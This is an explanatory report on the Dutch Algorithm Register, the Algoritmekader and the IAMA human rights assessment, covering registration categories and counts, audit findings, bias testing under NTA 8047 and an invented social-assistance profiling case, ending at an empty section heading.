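# The Dutch Algorithm Register and the instruments around it: the Algoritmekader, the IAMA and supervision by the data protection authority

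## What the Algorithm Register publishes and how the other instruments feed it

The Dutch Algorithm Register (*Algoritmeregister*) is a public website where government bodies describe the purpose, data and safeguards of algorithms they use. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK) runs the register and the Algoritmekader (Algorithm Framework), an online collection of the requirements for government algorithms, with measures and tools for meeting them. BZK also commissioned Utrecht University to develop the IAMA (*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*), a human rights impact assessment for algorithms. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), is responsible for supervision. Its Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA) has coordinated the oversight of algorithms since 2023, and the AP publishes a periodic report on their risks.

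The register and the instruments around it follow from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare allowance. The administration chose whom to check partly with an algorithm that scored applications for risk. Parliament responded with motions. One by the MP Jesse Klaver, from the 2020–2021 session, helped bring about the register, according to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). In a later motion, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz demanded that central government enter every new high-risk algorithm in the register and put it through an IAMA, Computable reported.

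The register opened in December 2022, though official documents disagree on the date. The Algorithm Register's own history gives December 2022, which fits a review that the transparency group Open State Foundation (2024) published "after 2 years", in December 2024. BZK's 2025 letter gives "early 2022", and its annual report for 2025 gives 2024. The 2024 date cannot be right, because ministers were already answering parliamentary questions about half-empty entries in 2023.

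### What belongs in the register

The register uses the Netherlands Court of Audit's definition of an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition is broad enough to cover both a model that has learned patterns from data and a fixed decision tree that checks whether a grant applicant meets the conditions. The Algorithm Register's page *About algorithms* defines an impactful algorithm as one that has legal consequences for people or that the government uses to classify them. It gives the benign example of finding people who are entitled to a provision so that the government can offer them help.

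"High-risk AI system" is a term from the EU's AI Act for systems in the categories that carry the act's strictest duties for permitted uses. One such category is deciding on access to public benefits. Under the act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens allowed for a possible partial delay to mid-2027. The Dutch ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems before the duties take effect. The act also provides for an EU database, separate from the Dutch register, in which providers must enter most high-risk systems and public authorities must enter their use of them. The Dutch register has a much wider scope, because an impactful algorithm does not have to be AI.

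Public bodies sort their algorithms into four categories, which the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) set out in a letter to parliament:

- A: high-risk AI systems under the AI Act
- B: algorithms with an impact on the citizens or organisations concerned
- C: algorithms that a body has other reasons to publish
- D: algorithms to which a ground for exception applies

Category B matters most in practice, but its definition varies between documents. The finance ministry's wording covers any impact on a citizen or organisation. The register's website refers to legal consequences or classification, and BZK's annual report for 2025 refers only to "direct legal consequences" for citizens. A department using the narrowest wording will find fewer algorithms to register than one using the widest.

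The body that uses an algorithm classifies it, and can draw on impact assessments to do so. In 2024 the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the prime minister's department, took an inventory, ran an impact analysis on each algorithm in use, concluded that one was impactful and published that one. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken counts risk selection techniques "as defined by" the AP among its impactful algorithms. These techniques choose which people or files receive closer checks. A motion by the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, started from the AP's conditions for lawful risk selection, one of which is that the people concerned can know about it. The motion led every department to draw up a plan for registering its category B algorithms.

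The register leaves out some algorithms and describes others only in part. In a letter of November 2025 to the Tweede Kamer, the government explained that potential fraudsters could adapt their behaviour to a published risk profile. In such cases a body may leave out the sensitive indicators or the whole algorithm, but must be able to justify the exception. The consumer and markets authority ACM leaves out sensitive indicators. It had 15 algorithms in the register by February 2026, some described only in broad terms, its staff explained in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). They also credited the register with forcing the ACM to decide what it regarded as an algorithm and to extend its internal list.

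No law requires anyone to take part. BZK announced a legal duty in December 2022, and the register's website still says one is coming, but in September 2025 the responsible state secretary judged it premature. Meanwhile, parliamentary pressure, agreements between ministries and a yearly count drive registration.

### One entry, field by field

The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has an entry in the Algorithm Register called *KOT scheme*. KOT stands for *kinderopvangtoeslag* (childcare allowance), and the scheme is part of the redress for parents harmed by the childcare allowance scandal. The entry follows version 1.0 of the Publication Standard, the common format for all descriptions, and the agency last changed it on June 8, 2026.

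| Field | Content of the KOT entry | Where an organisation gets the content |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Several algorithms together help determine whether parents qualify for the scheme and its components, check data, and monitor whether the agency has reached the parents | Its own knowledge of the process |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms | Its classification, which an impact analysis can support |
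| Impact assessment | DPIA, IAMA | The assessments it has carried out |
| Status | In use | Its own administration |
| Theme | Social Security | A choice of policy area |
| Begin and end date | January 2021 to December 2027 | Its own administration |
| Contact information | A mailbox at the agency for questions about the register | Its own administration |
| Link to publication website | The agency's site on the redress operation | Its own administration |
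| Link to source registration | Not applicable | Its internal register, if it has a public one |

Most of this is administrative, and the more substantive fields come later in the standard. The "Responsible use" section covers the algorithm's goal and impact, the considerations for and against using it, the role of human staff, risk management and the legal basis. The next section, on the algorithm's operation, covers the data, the technical method and the supplier.

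An agency that has done its assessments already holds much of the text it needs for a register entry. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky processing of personal data. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them, so it can supply the fields on data, legal basis and risk management. An IAMA covers the reasons for the algorithm, its effect on fundamental rights and the part people play in the decision, so it can supply the fields "goal and impact", "considerations" and "human intervention". The Algoritmekader comes earlier in the process. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties has collected the applicable norms and instruments in it, including the IAMA, so that an organisation can find out what it has to do before it has anything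 to describe.

But no information moves automatically from one instrument to the next. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), an editor at the organisation fills in a web form, publication takes several steps, and the organisation controls what it publishes. The text of a DPIA reaches the public only if someone rewrites it for the form.

Two other Algorithm Register entries from the redress operation, both in the impactful category, have a DPIA but no IAMA. *Overview of the status of those affected* describes an algorithm that flags where parents are getting stuck, and *UHT Attender* describes one that helps to inform parents in time. They may differ from the KOT entry because its algorithms help to determine entitlement, while these two support the handling of cases, but three entries are too few to establish a practice.

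Berkelland, a municipality in the east of the country, has an entry for an algorithm that passes on signals that a resident has fallen behind on payments, so that the municipality can offer help before serious debt or eviction. Like the KOT scheme, it is listed as impactful and in use. Its "Impact assessment" field reads "Field not filled in." An entry for a system that selects contractors for infrastructure tenders has the same category, status and blank field. Residents cannot tell from either entry whether the assessment was skipped or was done and not recorded there. The police have a model that ranks messages from a pool of millions to find planned murders and kidnappings. They have placed it under "Other algorithms", and its entry names no assessment either.

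Even a completed field gives only the name of the assessment. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) had to file a freedom of information request with the ten largest municipalities to see the actual documents. Eight of them missed the statutory deadline for a decision.

### How full the register is

The register held 675 entries on January 1, 2025, when Amsterdam's older municipal register merged into it, and 1,000 by September 9, 2025. By April 7, 2026, it had passed 1,300 entries from more than 500 organisations, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), and BZK was aiming for 1,600 within the year. The highest count, 1,424, comes from one of the register's search pages, which includes an entry changed on April 16, 2026, so the count dates from that day or later.

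These are counts of descriptions, so they are a poor guide to the number of algorithms. The KOT entry covers several algorithms, but four consecutive results on one search page describe the same commercial e-mail security product, Zivver, because each organisation that uses it can publish its own entry.

Estimates of how many algorithms are missing from the register differ widely. Open State Foundation calculated in December 2024 that public bodies had published 2 percent of all impactful government algorithms. The register held 675 entries across all categories a few weeks later, which implies a total of up to roughly 34,000 impactful algorithms. The ministries' own inventories at the end of that year listed 312 impactful algorithms that had yet to be published. The first estimate covers all of government and the second only the ministries and their executive agencies, but the gap is so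 large that one or both must be far off. In August 2025 the Nederlandse overheid (2025), replying to a report by the AP, agreed with the AP that the number of registrations was rising fast and that there was still some way to go.

The ministries had a more limited promise to keep, to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. By their own inventories they kept it. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, the annual report on central government's operations, has the following totals:

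| | High-risk AI systems | Impactful algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Registered during 2024 | 4 | 89 |
| Still to register at the end of 2024 | 15 | 312 |
| Registered during 2025 | 8 | 160 |
| Still to register at the end of 2025 | 0 | 90 |

The high-risk column does not add up to 15 registrations. At least seven systems left the waiting list without entering the register as high-risk AI. The clearest case is the education ministry, which had six high-risk systems and 100 impactful algorithms left to register at the end of 2024. It registered none of either kind in 2025, yet ended the year with no high-risk systems and ten impactful algorithms left to register. Reclassification, clustering or withdrawal from use could each explain this, but the annual report says only that inventories are a continuous process and that totals change. So "finished" means that the ministries had nothing left on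 lists they draw up and revise themselves.

The count also leaves out the police and the independent administrative bodies. Among the ministries, justice had the most high-risk AI. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) had published three systems and still had seven to publish. Finance has 62 of the 90 remaining impactful algorithms.

Municipalities probably publish most of the entries. The Netherlands has about 340 municipalities, far more than any other kind of body that could make up the 500 participants. The ministries' share is small, and Open State Foundation put it at 4 percent in December 2024. The annual report's figures, which count executive agencies with their ministry, add up to 261 high-risk and impactful entries over two years, about a fifth of the total in April 2026.

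### What the auditors found in 37 entries

BZK asked the Auditdienst Rijk (ADR), central government's internal audit service, to look at the quality of the entries as well as their number. The ADR compared 37 entries from ten national organisations with the Publication Standard. BZK's digital government site published the results on October 23, 2026, together with a separate ADR evaluation of the Algoritmekader. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarised both for municipal readers.

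The auditors found that the administrative fields were almost always in order, but the substantive fields mostly departed from the standard. Under "considerations", where an organisation should weigh the case for its algorithm, the entries listed almost only advantages. The impact-assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not understand a third of the entries.

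That pattern matches the division of labour in the worked entry. An official can fill in a start date or a contact address without consulting anyone, but an honest account of drawbacks has to come from an assessment. If the organisation has not done one, or the editor has never seen it, the field stays blank or is filled with promotional text. The audit cannot separate these two causes, because an empty field looks the same in either case. The problem was already known in 2023, when the government acknowledged in answers to the Tweede Kamer that organisations had left fields open, and named Utrecht as one municipality that was going to work on it.

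Five of the ten organisations also had no process for registering algorithms that they buy, and two of them called this a blind spot. Organisations were unsure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, and the ADR advised BZK to issue clear guidelines. The auditors thought one organisation's practice was worth copying. It assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately, instead of for the organisation as a whole, which takes more work but brings accountability closer to the people who run the algorithm.

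The audit covered 37 entries, under 3 percent of the register, and none came from a municipality. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole register. The finding on purchased software probably applies best to the other entries, since Gemeente.nu pointed out that municipalities often depend on suppliers.

### An algorithm that is not there

An audit of register entries cannot detect unregistered algorithms. One came to light on December 5, 2026, when the ANP news agency reported on an investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant (Dagblad010, *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme*, 2026). Since 2022, Dienst Toeslagen has used an algorithm named "Persoonlijk begeleiden" (personal guidance) to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare allowance. The agency offers them a personal adviser who helps them report changes in salary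 or living situation on time. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the algorithm had identified.

The purpose is to prevent debt, but the Court of Audit warned in May 2025 of serious defects. Advisers took notes on their conversations with parents, and colleagues who detect abuse could read these notes, so what a parent disclosed to get help might be used for supervision or fraud investigation. According to the newspaper, the agency still uses the algorithm and has not registered it. The ANP report includes no response from the agency.

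This is an impactful algorithm by the register's definition. It closely resembles the example on the register's website, and Berkelland has published one with a similar aim. The agency knows the procedure, since it updated several entries on the redress operation in the summer of 2026. But its backlog dates back to at least June 2025, when the finance ministry reported that Dienst Toeslagen had 26 clusters of algorithms in category B and 20 algorithms in category C, and had published five. The ministry blamed scarce capacity and the development of new algorithms. The revised plan was to publish 11 from category B in 2025 and the rest in 2026. In its information plan for 2026–2028, Dienst Toeslagen again committed to putting its algorithms in the national register, under its own safeguards framework. The Volkskrant story appeared less than four weeks before the agency's end-of-2026 deadline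 for category B.

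## How the Algoritmekader turns legal requirements into steps

The Algoritmekader covers the whole of government, from ministries to municipalities and water boards. *Reactie op informatieverzoek over gebruik AI overheid* (2024), the government's reply to a request for information, describes it as a uniform explanation of how to meet existing rules. The framework creates no duties of its own, but organisations that ignore it must still comply with the laws behind it.

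BZK maintains the text publicly on GitHub, a platform for sharing and editing code, so that people in the field can propose changes.

### Requirements, measures and tools

*Task Registry*, MinBZK's companion project on GitHub, defines the framework's three building blocks. The right-hand column applies them to an algorithm that profiles people.

| Building block | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
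| Requirement (*vereiste*) | Binding, because it comes from a law or another government rule | The organisation may not discriminate |
| Measure (*maatregel*) | Advice on meeting one or more requirements | Test whether the algorithm selects some groups more often than others |
| Tool (*hulpmiddel* or *instrument*) | Usually voluntary, sometimes mandatory | A DPIA, an IAMA or a standard method for bias tests |

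The requirements come from sources including the AI Act, the GDPR, the General Administrative Law Act, the Copyright Act and the government's baseline for information security. BZK took the measures from the audit frameworks of the Court of Audit and the ADR, from national and international standards, and from its own working group. Whether a tool is mandatory depends on the case. The DPIA is mandatory when an organisation processes personal data for automated risk selection, as BZK confirmed in *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter to parliament from June 2026.

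In the Task Registry, BZK's developers split this material further into tasks, which are specific actions such as working through a decision tree to find an algorithm's risk category under the AI Act. They aim to "bridge policy and running code", so that software can track what an organisation still has to do.

BZK also arranges the guidance by phases of an algorithm's life, from problem analysis to archiving. In the first phase, the organisation defines the problem and the limits on a solution. In the design phase, it chooses the architecture, algorithms and resources. An older BZK table lists these phases alongside those of other methods, including CRISP-DM, a widely used scheme for data projects whose first phase is "business understanding". A data team that already uses one of these methods can see where the government's phases fit.

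### From the ban on discrimination to a file of evidence

*Principes voor profilering* (2026), a progress report on government profiling, opens with the text of Article 1 of the Constitution, which requires equal treatment in equal cases and forbids discrimination on any ground. The General Equal Treatment Act sets out these rules in more detail for specific grounds, including religion, race, sex and nationality.

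Indirect discrimination is the harder problem for a profiling algorithm. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Cor Veenman, of the research organisation TNO, gives the example of an algorithm that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers. The algorithm contains no variable for origin, but cash is more common in some cultures than in others. Reading the code will not reveal this effect, so the appropriate measure is a bias test, in which the organisation looks at whom the algorithm selects.

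Government bodies can use NTA 8047 free of charge to carry out that test. An NTA, or Dutch Technical Agreement, is a set of voluntary agreements on a subject that has no formal standard yet. NEN, the Dutch standards institute, supervised the work on NTA 8047 from April 2025, and 35 organisations took part, including BZK and the tax administration. The agreement is for profiling algorithms that do not count as AI under the AI Act, such as fixed rules for selecting files, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026).

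The 65-page document is largely a checklist. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) lists its four areas: purpose and context, data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. One of the minimum requirements is a check on demographic parity, which means that a group's share of the people selected should be close to its share of the population. Suppose 10 percent of the population has a migration background and the algorithm selects 2,000 people for a check. Under parity, about 200 of them would have a migration background. If 400 do, twice that number, the organisation must either justify the difference or revise its approach.

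This calculation depends heavily on the comparison group. An algorithm that selects among benefit recipients can choose only from that group, whose composition may differ from that of the national population. The organisation also has to know who has a migration background. It often does not have this information, and the GDPR allows it to use such data only under strict conditions.

One way around the lack of data is the *Selectiviteitsscan*, which the government's economic research bureau CPB, Statistics Netherlands and the employee insurance agency UWV developed in 2025. It links UWV's data to Statistics Netherlands' records on characteristics such as sex and migration background, without UWV ever seeing the sensitive information. The three organisations tried it on an algorithm for people receiving unemployment benefit. The scan can also detect unequal selection by staff, so an organisation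 can compare its algorithm with human selection. CPB wants the scan to be available to the whole government, and the Ministerie van BZK is examining what that would require.

Alternatively, the organisation can use the sensitive data itself. According to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, September 2026), the AP told the finance ministry that the tax administration may do this in exceptional cases to check for discrimination.

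The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned Eindhoven University of Technology to compare such statistical methods with discrimination law. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) concludes that the two have elements in common, but that statistical tests alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. For example, an algorithm could give one nationality a higher risk score and another a lower one, and still select people with a migration background in proportion to their numbers. It would pass a test of demographic parity while treating people differently because of their nationality. Veenman likewise says that the NTA "does not act as a referee" and that responsibility stays with the organisation.

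At the end, the organisation needs a file that someone else can check. For this requirement, the file would contain the algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, the test results with the comparison group, the DPIA, and either the justification for any difference or a record of what the organisation changed. BZK considers it good practice to review a DPIA every three years if the processing has not changed.

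### Where the framework leads to the IAMA and the register

BZK recommends the IAMA in the Algoritmekader. Since 2022, a central government agreement has required ministries to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using an IAMA or something comparable. Version 2 of the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026) in turn refers users to the latest Algoritmekader for an overview of the main legal requirements.

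The framework also helps organisations register algorithms, as Digital Government noted in July 2025. No law requires registration, so publishing an entry counts as advice under the framework's definitions. An organisation can therefore meet every binding requirement in the Algoritmekader without appearing in the register.

### From a consortium's guide to version 2.1

The name "algoritmekader" is older than BZK's framework. A consortium on public control of algorithms that included BZK used it for a governance guide, *Handreiking governance voor een verantwoorde toepassing van algoritmen* (Wierenga, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022). In April 2022 Sem Nouws, a doctoral researcher at TU Delft, assessed the guide along with the consortium's other instruments. The assessment can identify problems that BZK inherited, but because it predates BZK's framework, it cannot show whether BZK solved them.

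Nouws (2022), in *Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes*, approved of the guide's broad definition of an algorithm and its demand for democratic and societal as well as legal legitimacy. But the guide gave organisations criteria to test against only for legal legitimacy. It listed the values at stake without explaining that an organisation has to weigh them against each other. It also had no separate test of whether the technical design was sound and carried out what policymakers had specified, so developers and policy staff could continue to work separately.

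Nouws's other main objection was that the guide told organisations to return to earlier steps after a "substantial change" but did not define the term. An organisation that counted only technical changes could keep an old assessment while using the algorithm for a new purpose. The three-year review of DPIAs raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide whether the processing has changed.

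BZK's framework began as the *Implementatiekader 'Verantwoorde inzet van algoritmen'* (2023), a 40-page draft dated June 30. The government had concluded from earlier failures that organisations set no clear criteria before developing algorithms and checked design choices too late. The draft therefore described the life cycle of algorithms and included a chapter of obligations and guidelines, grouped under themes such as human control, technical robustness and privacy.

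By early 2025 this static document had become version 2.1, an interactive site on GitHub called the Algoritmekader, which included a decision aid for the AI Act. Municipal officials objected that GitHub is better suited to software developers than to them, and the BZK team acknowledged the criticism at a webinar in February, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader moet gemeenten helpen bij AI worsteling*. One participant asked who in an organisation should be responsible for algorithms. Her employer had set up a working group, and she saw a risk that nobody in it would feel responsible.

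The team also announced that 2.1 would be the last release because of the cost, but BZK has added material since. After a 2025 motion by the MP Michiel van Nispen, it included a recommendation to study whether automated risk selection influences how staff then handle a file. The framework now also has a page on automated risk selection, a subject on which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) had advised. The AP later called on the new cabinet to invest in the framework and the register, and noted that smaller organisations have little capacity to control the technology they use.

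### The plan to make it auditable

BZK wants to turn the Algoritmekader into an auditable framework, because an auditor can judge little in a guide made up of advice. The plan also appears in the national digitalisation strategy. State secretary Eddie van Marum explained it to parliament in September 2025 in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

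An auditable norm is one that an outsider can check against evidence. "Do not discriminate" is too general to check. A norm requiring an organisation to test its selections every year, record any difference between groups and have a named manager approve the explanation would be specific enough, because an auditor could ask for the test, the record and the approval. The customs service, Douane, already has a framework of this kind for its own algorithms. For each subject, the framework gives a control objective, the risk of falling short of it and the evidence to check. Under governance, for example, the service must have analysed an algorithm's risks and either accepted them or taken measures against them.

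Under BZK's plan, an independent IT auditor would check whether an organisation's systems, processes and controls meet the norms and issue an audit statement. The organisation's leadership would then answer for that statement to the municipal council or another governing body. Van Marum calls this horizontal supervision and wants regulators such as the AP to build on it. The statement's value would depend on how well the norms capture the law, and a council could receive a clean statement about an algorithm that a court later finds discriminatory.

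The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (BZK) asked the Centre for Information Security and Privacy Protection (CIP) to work out the norms with the IT auditing profession. The project was still under way in June 2026, when BZK listed it among its current efforts to strengthen safeguards. Van Marum cited this auditable framework as one of the reasons for not yet making registration a legal duty.

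### What the ADR found at eight national bodies

Van Marum also announced that the ADR would investigate whether the Algoritmekader was practical and auditable. The auditors examined eight national organisations, including the tax administration, UWV and the Child Care and Protection Board. BZK published the results in October 2026, together with the audit of register entries.

Six of the eight barely knew the framework beforehand. Gemeente.nu reported that staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex and inaccessible, and that the ADR concluded it exists mainly on paper. The auditors also found that it concentrates on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as those used for automated risk selection. This is a serious gap because the government's best-known failure involved selecting parents for checks, and its fixed selection rules often fall outside the AI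 Act.

Only three of the eight could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. The other five may have been processing data lawfully, but the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the missing evidence is itself a failing. Only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. This also weakens the discrimination test, because an organisation that finds an unequal selection has to justify it, and will struggle to do so if it cannot show that the algorithm achieves its aim.

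Eight organisations are a small sample, and none was a municipality. But the Auditdienst Rijk (ADR) had found a similar problem before, with a BZK guide on preventing discrimination in the design of algorithms. *Bekendheid, toepasbaarheid en toegevoegde waarde handreiking 'non-discriminatie by design'* (ADR, 2023) reported that few people knew the guide and that organisations mostly applied it indirectly, through their own policies. The Algoritmekader may have some influence in the same way, since staff can follow an internal rule without knowing where it came from. The poor results on GDPR evidence suggest that any such influence has not been enough.

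The ADR proposed a decision tree that would show an organisation only the requirements for its type of algorithm and its current phase. It also wants the framework to fit better with the DPIA, the AI Act and BIO2.0, the new version of the government's information security baseline. Gemeente.nu presents these proposals as the way BZK wants to improve the framework. The existing decision aid, which Digital Government announced in January 2025, helps organisations determine which EU rules apply to their AI systems. The new tree would also have to guide officials who work with a simple list of selection rules, for whom NTA 8047 is the more useful tool. BZK still has to decide which organisations should start using NTA 8047, and plans pilots to find out.

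## How the IAMA examines an algorithm's effect on human rights

The IAMA is a questionnaire for a team of people with different jobs. They agree on an answer to each question and write it down before their organisation decides to develop, buy or use an algorithm. Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis wrote version 1 for Utrecht University in 2021. Gerards, Muis and Vankan wrote version 2 with Julia Straatman and Max Boiten, and Digital Government announced it on February 17, 2026.

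The *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* is for impactful algorithms as well as high-risk AI systems, so both simple decision rules and neural networks can need one. The assessment team examines the whole process around the algorithm, including the decisions that staff base on its output. The team also has to deal with problems that predate the algorithm.

An IAMA realistically takes at least six hours of meetings. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, suggest two three-hour sessions or three two-hour sessions, held a week or two apart and led by a chair with no stake in the outcome. The project leader, the client, data scientists and an expert in the policy field can take part, as can outsiders such as an interest group. A lawyer is essential. At least two people must understand the technology well enough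 to question it, so that the team does not depend on one person's word. If nobody can answer a question, the team makes it an action point with a named owner.

### The four parts

| Part | What the team discusses | What can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | The problem, the goal, public values, the legal basis and responsibilities | The AI Act bans the system, a required legal basis is missing, or nobody can be held responsible |
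| 2. What? | The type of algorithm, its data, bias, accuracy, ownership and security | The team does not yet know what type of algorithm it wants |
| 3. How? | The decisions based on the output, the role of staff, communication, monitoring, complaints and effects on people | No separate stopping rule |
| 4. Human rights | The rights at stake, the seriousness of any infringement, effectiveness and alternatives | The algorithm seriously infringes a right and a realistic, less harmful alternative exists |

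In Part 1, the team sets a goal precise enough to test later. "Protecting national security" is too vague, while a target for reducing staff workload by next year can be checked. The team also outlines an exit strategy, because an organisation that has already spent a lot on a project may feel unable to abandon it.

The questions in Part 2 depend on how the algorithm's rules were made. If experts wrote them, the team asks where the experts' knowledge came from and whether others agree with it. If a computer learned them from data, the team examines the data. With generative AI, the team usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to look for bias in the output. When a process uses several algorithms, Gerards and colleagues advise completing Part 2 separately for each, starting with the one closest to the final result, and completing the other parts once for the whole process.

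The team also has to consider errors before the algorithm goes into use, because staff may not be able to see them afterwards. For example, an official who receives only the files the algorithm selected never sees the ones it wrongly left out.

Part 3 covers side effects outside the process. Gerards and colleagues give the example of cars that scan number plates for parking enforcement. The cars could not recognise a disabled parking permit behind a windscreen, so permit holders had to register their number plates in a database. Each municipality has its own database, so disabled drivers who travel around the country have to register repeatedly. Enforcement became more efficient for the municipalities, but part of the work moved to people who already deal with a lot of bureaucracy.

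### The rights test on an invented case

In this invented example, a municipality pays social assistance to 4,000 households and can check 400 files a year. It wants a model to choose those 400 by predicting which households have unreported income. The model is trained on earlier investigations and uses household composition, late paperwork and postcode. A selected household must hand over bank statements and may receive a home visit.

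**Which rights are affected?** The team always considers equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights together with good administration. As a rule of thumb, it adds one or two rights specific to the subject. In this case it adds respect for private life, because of the home visits, and the right to social security, because a wrong decision could leave a household without income.

**Does a specific law already settle the matter?** The lawyer answers this question. Where legislation or case law is clear, the team applies it and can skip the remaining steps for that right. The municipality processes personal data to profile people, so the team pauses the IAMA to carry out a DPIA, then adds the main answers to the IAMA. Equal treatment statutes do not always cover government decisions, though the ban on racial discrimination does cover social security. Where no statute applies, the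 team uses the Constitution and human rights treaties and continues the test.

The team judges how serious the infringement is by how close the affected interest lies to the core of the right and how far the algorithm restricts it. Gerards and colleagues contrast a light infringement of privacy, by an app that suggests a quieter cycling route that anyone can ignore, with a serious one, by an algorithm that uses data on sexual behaviour to exclude blood donors. In the invented case, the infringement is serious because the home is close to the core of privacy and a household that depends on the benefit can hardly refuse a check. Using the postcode makes it worse, because a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, and unequal treatment on a protected ground almost always counts as serious.

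**Does the algorithm work?** The more serious the infringement, the stronger the evidence has to be that the algorithm works. Suppose staff find unreported income in 32 of 400 randomly chosen files (8 percent) and in 60 of the 400 that the model chooses (15 percent). The model nearly doubles the yield, but staff check 340 of the households it selects (85 percent) and find nothing. If the 8 percent holds for all 4,000 households, 320 have unreported income and the model misses 260 of them.

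**Is it necessary, and is the balance acceptable?** The team now looks for alternatives. Suppose a direct comparison with wage records would find 50 of the model's 60 cases without scoring anyone or visiting any homes. That comparison is also an algorithm and needs its own legal justification, but it burdens far fewer people. Under the IAMA, an organisation cannot call an algorithm that seriously infringes human rights necessary if a realistic, less harmful alternative exists, so the model fails the necessity test.

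Without that alternative, the team would have looked for ways to reduce the harm, such as removing the postcode, asking for documents before visiting anyone and regularly testing which groups the model selects. It would then have weighed the remaining risks against the benefits, and the responsible manager would have had to decide whether to accept those risks.

The team decides by discussion how important an interest is, so the test produces no score that an outsider could recalculate. Officials who have never received a home visit may rate one as less intrusive than the household does.

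### What trials and evaluations found

In July 2022 BZK sought participants for trials by offering municipalities and provinces with their own algorithm registers help in assessing one or two algorithms, according to e-mails released by Zuid-Holland (2022). BZK estimated that the sessions would take each employee about five hours.

Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of IT specialists, later published lessons from 15 assessments carried out between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Some of the algorithms were still ideas, some were in development and others were already in use. Privacy-web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports that participants were sceptical at first but often came away positive, and that they valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together. They also found the process time-consuming and some questions irrelevant.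 Scheduling was difficult, and teams often did not know when an answer was good enough.

These sessions were guided, and Straatman and Muis, who co-wrote the report, went on to write version 2 of the IAMA. The participants' enthusiasm is good evidence that the IAMA prompts useful discussion, but much weaker evidence that the discussion changes algorithms.

*Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023) evaluated Rotterdam's controls on algorithms in July 2023. The city had completed four IAMAs, had two under way and planned four more. One of those under way would not be finished because the city had stopped developing the algorithm. The evaluation concluded that the IAMAs were too non-committal and that the city needed to follow up the resulting actions more strictly. It also warned that the city had not secured enough capacity to guide the assessments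 if demand grew.

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the written quality of completed IAMAs. For a study commissioned by BZK, they graded ten version 1 IAMAs from five government organisations, question by question. Four were good, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

| Part of version 1 | Questions | Complete answers | Adequate but brief | Incomplete |
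|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| 2. What? | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| 3. How? | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| 4. Human rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% |

The remaining answers were unreadable or concerned questions that did not apply. In Part 4, teams most often gave inadequate answers about necessity, because they had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. In the invented case, that would have meant approving the model without considering the wage records. Some teams argued that an algorithm was effective because it improved on the old way of working, without showing that it achieved its goal.

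Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. They consistently assessed privacy better than other rights, probably because they know data protection law and can consult guidance from the AP. Teams also tended to describe benefits to their own organisation when asked about effects on citizens.

BZK invited dozens of organisations but only five supplied documents, so the sample may well make the IAMA look better than it is. Blijden and colleagues could judge only whether the answers fitted the questions, not whether they were true. But a good discussion can still produce a thin document, and all five organisations valued the conversations. The IAMA took between one week and a year and a half to complete.

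The organisations found the IAMA most useful while an algorithm was still in development. They felt that using it on an algorithm already in use was "overdue maintenance", often done without the people who had designed the algorithm.

### What version 2 changes

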